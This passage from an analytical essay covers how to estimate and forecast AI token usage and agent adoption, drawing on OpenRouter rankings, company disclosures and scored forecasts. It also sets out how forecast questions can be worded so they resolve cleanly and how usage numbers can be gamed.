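Some analysts instead add up estimates for the big companies. In September 2025, Tunguz's *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* estimated a world total of 88 trillion tokens a day. He put Google and Microsoft's Azure at 33 trillion each, six smaller cloud companies at about 2 trillion each, and OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 trillion each. This is, as he says, "very rough math", since Google and Azure make up three quarters of the total. I/O Fund cites a Microsoft figure of 50 trillion tokens for a record month, or about 1.6 trillion a day, which is a twentieth of what Tunguz assumed for Azure. Microsoft may have counted fewer products, but if its figure is the better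 one, the total falls to 57 trillion. Tunguz's guess for OpenAI was too low, since OpenAI's API alone averaged 8.6 trillion a day in October.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, estimated in an earlier post in his newsletter, Interconnects, that ChatGPT processed more tokens than Azure and fewer than Google, both of which had published token counts. That range is wide but avoids false precision. The estimate contradicts Tunguz's list, which has Azure level with Google and OpenAI far below both.

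In his more recent *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) turns to open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, and calls all measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise". He relies mainly on token counts that three companies specialising in open models (Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI) have announced, along with open models' share of OpenRouter's volume. He finds near-exponential growth, then compares the totals with Google's to judge their scale. Amazon and Microsoft probably run a lot of open models too, but Lambert hasn't seen either publish a breakdown.

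The Fireworks figures show why growth is hard to estimate. I/O Fund reports 10 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, 15 trillion in April 2026 and 40 trillion in mid-July. Usage therefore grew 7% a month until April and 39% a month afterwards, so the estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. In early November, Fireworks again announced more than 40 trillion a day, but counted only models that customers had customised. A reader who missed the change would conclude that growth had stopped.

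Fireworks also said that this part of its business had more than doubled since the summer, and Lambert expects the company's total to be well above 100 trillion. An increase from 40 trillion in July to 100 trillion would be 2.5-fold growth, so his estimate is plausible, but it assumes that the rest of the business grew about as fast as the customised models.

Adding the companies' token volumes together would count some tokens twice. OpenRouter lists Together among the providers that run models for its customers, so a request that OpenRouter sends to Together appears in both companies' volumes.

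The research group Epoch AI calculates how many tokens per second the world's existing chips could produce, because it finds future demand for tokens hard to estimate. That demand depends on what models learn to do and how quickly people adopt them. The calculation models the time chips take to read a prompt separately from the time they take to write the answer. The result is an upper limit on use, which could show that an estimate scaled up from OpenRouter is impossibly high, but only after an adjustment for caching. Chips do very little work on cached tokens, so a dashboard could show more tokens than the chips could process from scratch.

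Total computing power is also hard to estimate from one part of it. Epoch AI argues that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, though the leading laboratories may capture a much larger share within a few years. Until then, their use of chips can grow faster than the world's supply, just as OpenRouter's tokens can grow faster than the world's use of models. Scaling up from the leading laboratories would therefore count their gain in share as growth in the total.

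Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* is a good example of how to present an uncertain total. It estimates how much computing power each leading AI company uses, starting from disclosures such as OpenAI's electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later. It gives each uncertain input a range of possible values and explains the choice of range. The model draws from those ranges many times and reports a median and a 90% interval for every step. A reader who disagrees with one input can see how much it affects the result. The same method would work for agent tasks, with ranges for coverage, tokens per task and agents' share of spending, although the interval would be very wide.

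### The case for one source

Given these problems, a forecaster might do better with a single source whose definitions and gaps are well understood. A constant bias cancels out of growth estimates, so a narrow but stable source can measure growth better than a broad collection of unstable ones.

Suppose one source has an error of 5 percentage points and four others have errors of 15 points, with a correlation of 0.6 among the four. A plain average of all five has an error of about 10 points, twice that of the good source alone. Even with the best weights, adding the four weak sources reduces the error only from 5 points to 4.6. That is a small gain for the work of collecting and correcting them, and having many signals to choose from also lets forecasters drop the ones that don't fit their expectations.

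Using a single source also makes it easier to notice changes in how the data is collected. Someone who reads every edition of one survey will see when the question changes, but would probably miss it if they were downloading fifteen series.

It is hard to know which single source is best. Dubach calls Google's token count "the clearest public series we have", and it covers a long period and rises steeply, but the AI summaries in Search inflate it. Anthropic's revenue is probably the best single source for paid agent use, because it is clearly defined and a good part of it comes from coding agents. Used alone, it would have given a growth estimate of 23 or 24% a month for 2026, well inside the combined range.

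Anthropic's accounts can't show whether its customers are new to agents or came from OpenAI, and confusing the two could cause a larger error than all the others. The sensible compromise is to base the estimate on Anthropic's revenue, check it against Ramp's total spending across all AI companies, and lower it only if growth in both slows and prices haven't fallen.

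## Making and resolving forecasts from usage data

The only way to test an estimate like 20% a month is to turn it into a prediction about a number that somebody will publish. Loosely worded predictions are hard to score. The State of AI Report (2026), whose publishers grade their own predictions, recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses for 2025, which is a success rate of 20% to 70% depending on how the partial hits are counted.

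### Questions with a clear answer

"Will agents be widely deployed by 2028?" has no clear answer. People could disagree about "agents", "widely" and "deployed", and about whether "by 2028" means before that year starts or before it ends. These three versions are better, and each has a different target quantity:

1. Organisations: in the first global survey on the state of AI that McKinsey publishes in 2027, will at least 40% of all respondents report that their organisations are scaling AI agents somewhere in the business?
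2. Tasks: in Amplifying's Coding Agents Index, will at least 35% of sampled public pull requests have a visible agent mark, averaged over the first day of September, October, November and December 2027?
3. Spending: will Anthropic report revenue of at least $50 billion for the third quarter of 2027 in a US securities filing by 31 December 2027?

| Question | Starting point | What to save | If the publisher changes its method or stops |
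|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 23%, mid-2025 | The report and the wording of the question | Void if the survey no longer separates scaling from experimenting |
| Tasks | 17.8%, 1 December 2026 | The index page on each of the four days | Count only the kinds of mark on the December 2026 list; void if that isn't possible |
| Spending | $17.0 billion, third quarter of 2026 | The filing | Use gross revenue if the filing gives it; otherwise void |

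Knowing the starting point helps forecasters judge how demanding a threshold is. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of organisations at least scaling AI of any kind rose by only six points in a year, to 44%, so 40% for agents alone is a high threshold. The words "all respondents" are included because large companies are further ahead. At companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 54% of respondents report scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third at smaller companies.

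The question about tasks uses an average because Amplifying's readings ranged from 17.8% to 32.5% in autumn 2026. The question about spending has the most reliable source but is the least directly related to agents, since Anthropic's revenue includes other uses. A question about the share of OpenRouter's tokens on agentic keys would concern agents directly, but its source would be less reliable because OpenRouter could change the answer by moving a cut-off that it doesn't publish.

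Forecasters have needed a rule for changes in method. In late 2024, the AI Digest website asked people whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high during 2025. The median forecast was 40%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records that OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question had no answer.

Voiding a question is usually the fairest way to settle a bet, but it is less suitable for tracking one's own accuracy. Companies may be more likely to stop publishing a number when it is disappointing, so voiding those questions would remove many of the cases where an optimistic forecaster was wrong. Forecasters can avoid this bias by naming a substitute source in advance.

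### Which figure counts

OpenRouter's rankings page replaces old figures with new ones. *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, put the top DeepSeek model at 85.9 trillion tokens for 30 November to 6 December, while OpenRouter's page showed 77.8 trillion for the week to 7 December. A question about whether the model would process 80 trillion tokens "in the first week of December" could therefore resolve as yes using Yicai's figure and no using OpenRouter's.

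Reports can also give different figures for the same past week. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) reported 10.2 trillion tokens for Tencent's Hy4 flash in its first week. A week later, *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍；DeepSeek连续六周位居第一，腾讯混元冲进前二* (宋, 2026) reported 26.6 trillion for the second week, up 47%, which implies 18.1 trillion for the first. OpenRouter's thirty-day total fits the higher figure better. A forecast question should therefore specify whether the first published figure or a later correction counts.

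The same two outlets reported different token totals for American models in the week to 29 November. 宋 reported 13.94 trillion, down 27%, while 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, reported 18.27 trillion, down 5%. The lower total covers the top nine models and the higher one covers the top ten. The difference of 4.33 trillion tokens probably comes from a single free model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had just fallen out of the top nine.

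Counting requests instead of tokens can reverse an answer. In the week to 6 December, Chinese models in the top ten processed more than six times as many tokens as American ones. But 刘 also reports that four American companies received 46.9% of text requests and four Chinese companies 43.9%. Across the platform, weekly requests had grown about 7-fold in a year, from 1.1 billion to 8.16 billion, while tokens had grown 38-fold, so the average request had become about five times as long.

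### An extrapolation that failed

An estimate from around 2 November 2026 put OpenRouter's doubling time at 10.5 weeks. The platform had processed 172 trillion tokens in the week to 11 October, so the forecast for six weeks later would be

172 × 2^(6 ÷ 10.5) = 256 trillion

The actual figure was 210 trillion, 18% lower. Growth from 172 to 210 trillion in six weeks corresponds to a doubling time of about 21 weeks.

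The estimate described the past year fairly well. Yicai Global reported 7.18 trillion tokens for the week to 24 November 2025, and growth from there to 210 trillion is a doubling every 10.7 weeks. But growth had been very uneven. By June, volume was about 29 trillion a week, based on the annual rate in Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year*. It then grew nearly fivefold to 137 trillion in early September, according to EconoTimes, doubling every five or six weeks. From then to 11 October, the doubling time was about 15 weeks.

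A forecaster could therefore have seen the slowdown before making the forecast. Extending the 15-week rate would have given 227 trillion, much closer to the result. Publishing a range would have been better still. Doubling times between 8 and 30 weeks give 198 to 289 trillion, a wide range that reflects how much the growth rate had already changed that year.

The forecaster should also have allowed for a few models having a large effect on the total. The next two weeks showed how large:

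| Week ending | Actual tokens (trillions) | Forecast with 10.5-week doubling | Doubling time since 11 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November | 194 | 239 | 29 weeks |
| 22 November | 210 | 256 | 21 weeks |
| 29 November | 252 | 273 | 13 weeks |
| 6 December | 235 | 292 | 18 weeks |

Adding one more week of data cut the measured doubling time from 21 weeks to 13, and adding another raised it to 18. DeepSeek's top model accounted for 35 trillion tokens of the 42 trillion-token rise in the week to 29 November, and for 14 trillion of the 17 trillion-token fall the following week.

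Six weeks is too short to establish a lasting slowdown. If launches, holidays and special offers typically push a week's total 10% above or below its underlying level, the 95% range for growth between 11 October and 22 November runs from a fall of about 7% to a doubling every nine weeks. That range includes the original doubling time of 10.5 weeks. The slower growth since early September is somewhat better evidence because it covers more time, but a popular new model could end the slowdown.

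The choice of rate matters far more over a year. Starting from 210 trillion tokens a week, a 10.5-week doubling time gives about 6,500 trillion a week by November 2027, and a 21-week doubling time gives about 1,200 trillion. Under the higher forecast, OpenRouter alone would process nearly as much as the previous section's estimate for the whole world in November 2026. That is possible, but a forecaster who predicts it should explain where the customers would come from.

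### How forecasters have done

Few forecasts of agent use itself have been scored, so the nearest record is for AI companies' revenue. AI Digest's survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and received answers from 421 people, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (AI Digest, 2025). The respondents were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

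The forecasting platform Metaculus asked the same revenue question and shows nine people's forecasts from February 2025 (Metaculus, 2025). The AI Futures Project, a research group, made predictions in its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, and scored them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Forecast | Question, for the end of 2025 | Forecast value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest, median | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
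| Metaculus, median | The same | $18.2 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI 2027 | OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| AI Digest, median | Best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest, median | Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest, median | Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

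Part of the revenue error came from the question, in which AI Digest gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion. By that reckoning, the old starting figure explains nearly half of the error (on a log scale), and faster growth than people expected explains the rest. Epoch AI puts more weight on growth, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold.

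Some people may also have misread "annualised" revenue as the total for the year. Epoch AI looked at 33 written explanations and found nine that clearly used annualised revenue, two that clearly used the full-year total and 22 that were too vague to tell. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, thought at first that this misreading explained her own forecast of $17 billion. She then concluded on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had probably just multiplied the starting figure she was given.

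On Metaculus, half of the probability lay between $13.8 billion and $26.2 billion. The outcome was above that range, which should happen a quarter of the time, so this one result isn't evidence that the forecasters were overconfident. Another version of the question, Metaculus' *Total OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI annualized revenues 2025* (2024), stayed open until the end of 2025 and reached an estimate of $29.8 billion. That estimate was very accurate, but it was presumably made late in the year, when the companies had already published most of the information needed to answer the question. Forecasts made at different times shouldn't count equally in a comparison of accuracy.

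Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined annualised revenue in December 2026 is $110 billion, and her 80th percentile is $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Unless revenue fell in the autumn, her median will probably be too low again, though revenue could easily fall within her range.

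AI Futures Project compares the pace of actual progress with the pace in its scenario, AI 2027. It concluded that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, although revenue was slightly ahead. That figure is an average across categories of predictions. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of the 15 concern computing power. The scenario had the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. Anthropic passed that in the third quarter, when its revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

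The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks a panel of 339 experts, called LEAP, to make monthly forecasts about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel's best-known forecasts are for 2030 and later, so nobody can score them yet.

One of those results shows how a badly worded question can mislead. LEAP asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, pointed out the mistake. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", the average would be 23% even though nobody expected "rapid" to win. The institute has since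 corrected the wording, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Expertise may improve forecasts less than one would expect. In an earlier tournament with 169 participants, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong general forecasting record) were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Businesses' expectations about their own use of AI often didn't come true either, according to research summarised in the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Research Spotlight*. If 60% of firms in a survey plan to use agents next year, that is therefore weak evidence that 60% will.

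### Does fast adoption mean advanced AI is closer?

Some forecasters treat adoption as evidence about AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will be able to do most human work. The AI Futures Project calls revenue and company valuations "decent indicators of the real-world value that AI is providing". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites the fast growth of Claude Code's revenue as part of its evidence that agentic coding had progressed faster than expected. The reasoning is that companies won't keep paying for agents that don't work. Revenue also funds more chips and research, so adoption could speed up progress as well as reflect it.

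Others argue that use mostly reflects price, fashion or trial, and OpenRouter's rankings lend them support. In late November, seven of its ten most used models were Chinese, but the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked eleventh, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. 刘 also reports UBS Securities' view that customers used to care mainly about capability but now care more about value for money.

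Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, doesn't think price explains everything. He told Chu that DeepSeek's rise was notable because the company had sharply raised the prices of its latest flagship models in August. But the DeepSeek models at the top of OpenRouter's table are from its cheaper Flash line, so their rise isn't strong evidence for his view.

The effects of price and capability are also hard to separate. Customers will only switch to a cheap model if it is good enough for the job, so a move to cheap models may mean that they can now do tasks that once needed the best model.

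Another objection is that agents' capabilities can grow faster than their use. Companies need time to change how they work, and customers may not trust an agent with jobs it could already do. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey results mostly support him, with revenue as the main exception.

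The two sides should expect different things:

| What to watch | If adoption reflects capability | If it reflects price, fashion or trial |
|---|---|---|
| Prices stop falling | Use keeps growing | Growth slows sharply |
| A free offer ends | Most regular users stay and pay | Most leave |
| Work per user | People hand over longer and harder jobs | People run the same jobs with more tokens |
| Results | Merged code and closed customer cases rise with use | Use rises much faster than results |

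People who think AI can already do much more than it is used for would expect large gains on tests and inside AI companies while use elsewhere rises slowly. For them, slow adoption is weak evidence of what AI can do.

The evidence so far is mixed. Longer Codex jobs and Anthropic's rising revenue support the first column, while the collapse in Hy4 flash's use and flat spending on OpenRouter support the second. Revenue is much better evidence of capability than token counts are, because customers have to pay to use the product.

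Adoption data should usually change a timeline forecast only modestly. Suppose a forecaster gives short timelines a 50% chance, and expects fast revenue growth with 80% probability if timelines are short and 50% if they are long. Seeing fast growth should raise the probability of short timelines to about 62% (0.8 ÷ 1.3). Fast adoption is stronger evidence for near-term economic effects than for short timelines, because an agent has to be in use before it can affect output.

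The AI Futures Project's own forecasts fit this pattern. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added revenue as a way to forecast when AI could replace human programmers at a leading AI company, but the project's timelines became only slightly shorter. The large change came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. A speedup like that can happen inside one company and hardly show up in public usage data.

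### Gaming the number

When a number settles bets or makes headlines, some people have a reason to inflate it. Token counts are especially cheap to inflate. 宋 gives Hy4 flash's launch price as 0.02 yuan per million cached tokens, so a trillion would cost 20,000 yuan, or about $3,000. In early December, the gap between ninth and tenth place on OpenRouter was 0.84 trillion tokens. At that price, someone could close the gap for about $2,500, plus a little for the output, by having a program send the same long text repeatedly.

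A model's own maker could do this even more cheaply, because it would get back most of what it paid. It would still pay OpenRouter's fee and the cost of running the model. The public figures contain no evidence that a company has done this, but the rankings alone aren't enough to rule it out.

The pull request question can also be manipulated. If someone used a script to open 500 marked pull requests just before Amplifying took a sample of about 2,000, the marked share would rise from roughly 18% to about 38%, above the 35% threshold. Choosing the sampling dates at random after the bet has closed would make this harder, because the script would have to run for months.

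Companies can also change a usage figure without faking anything. A model company could start a free offer during the week used to resolve a forecast, or change a default so that more requests count as agent use. A question about paid tokens or spending would exclude the free offer. Averaging over two or three months would reduce the effect of any short campaign.

The question about Anthropic's revenue is the hardest of the three to manipulate, because faking revenue would be fraud. But the company could offer discounts to customers who bring work forward into the third quarter. If the result is just above $50 billion, a forecaster should check whether fourth-quarter revenue was unusually weak before treating the result as evidence of faster growth.
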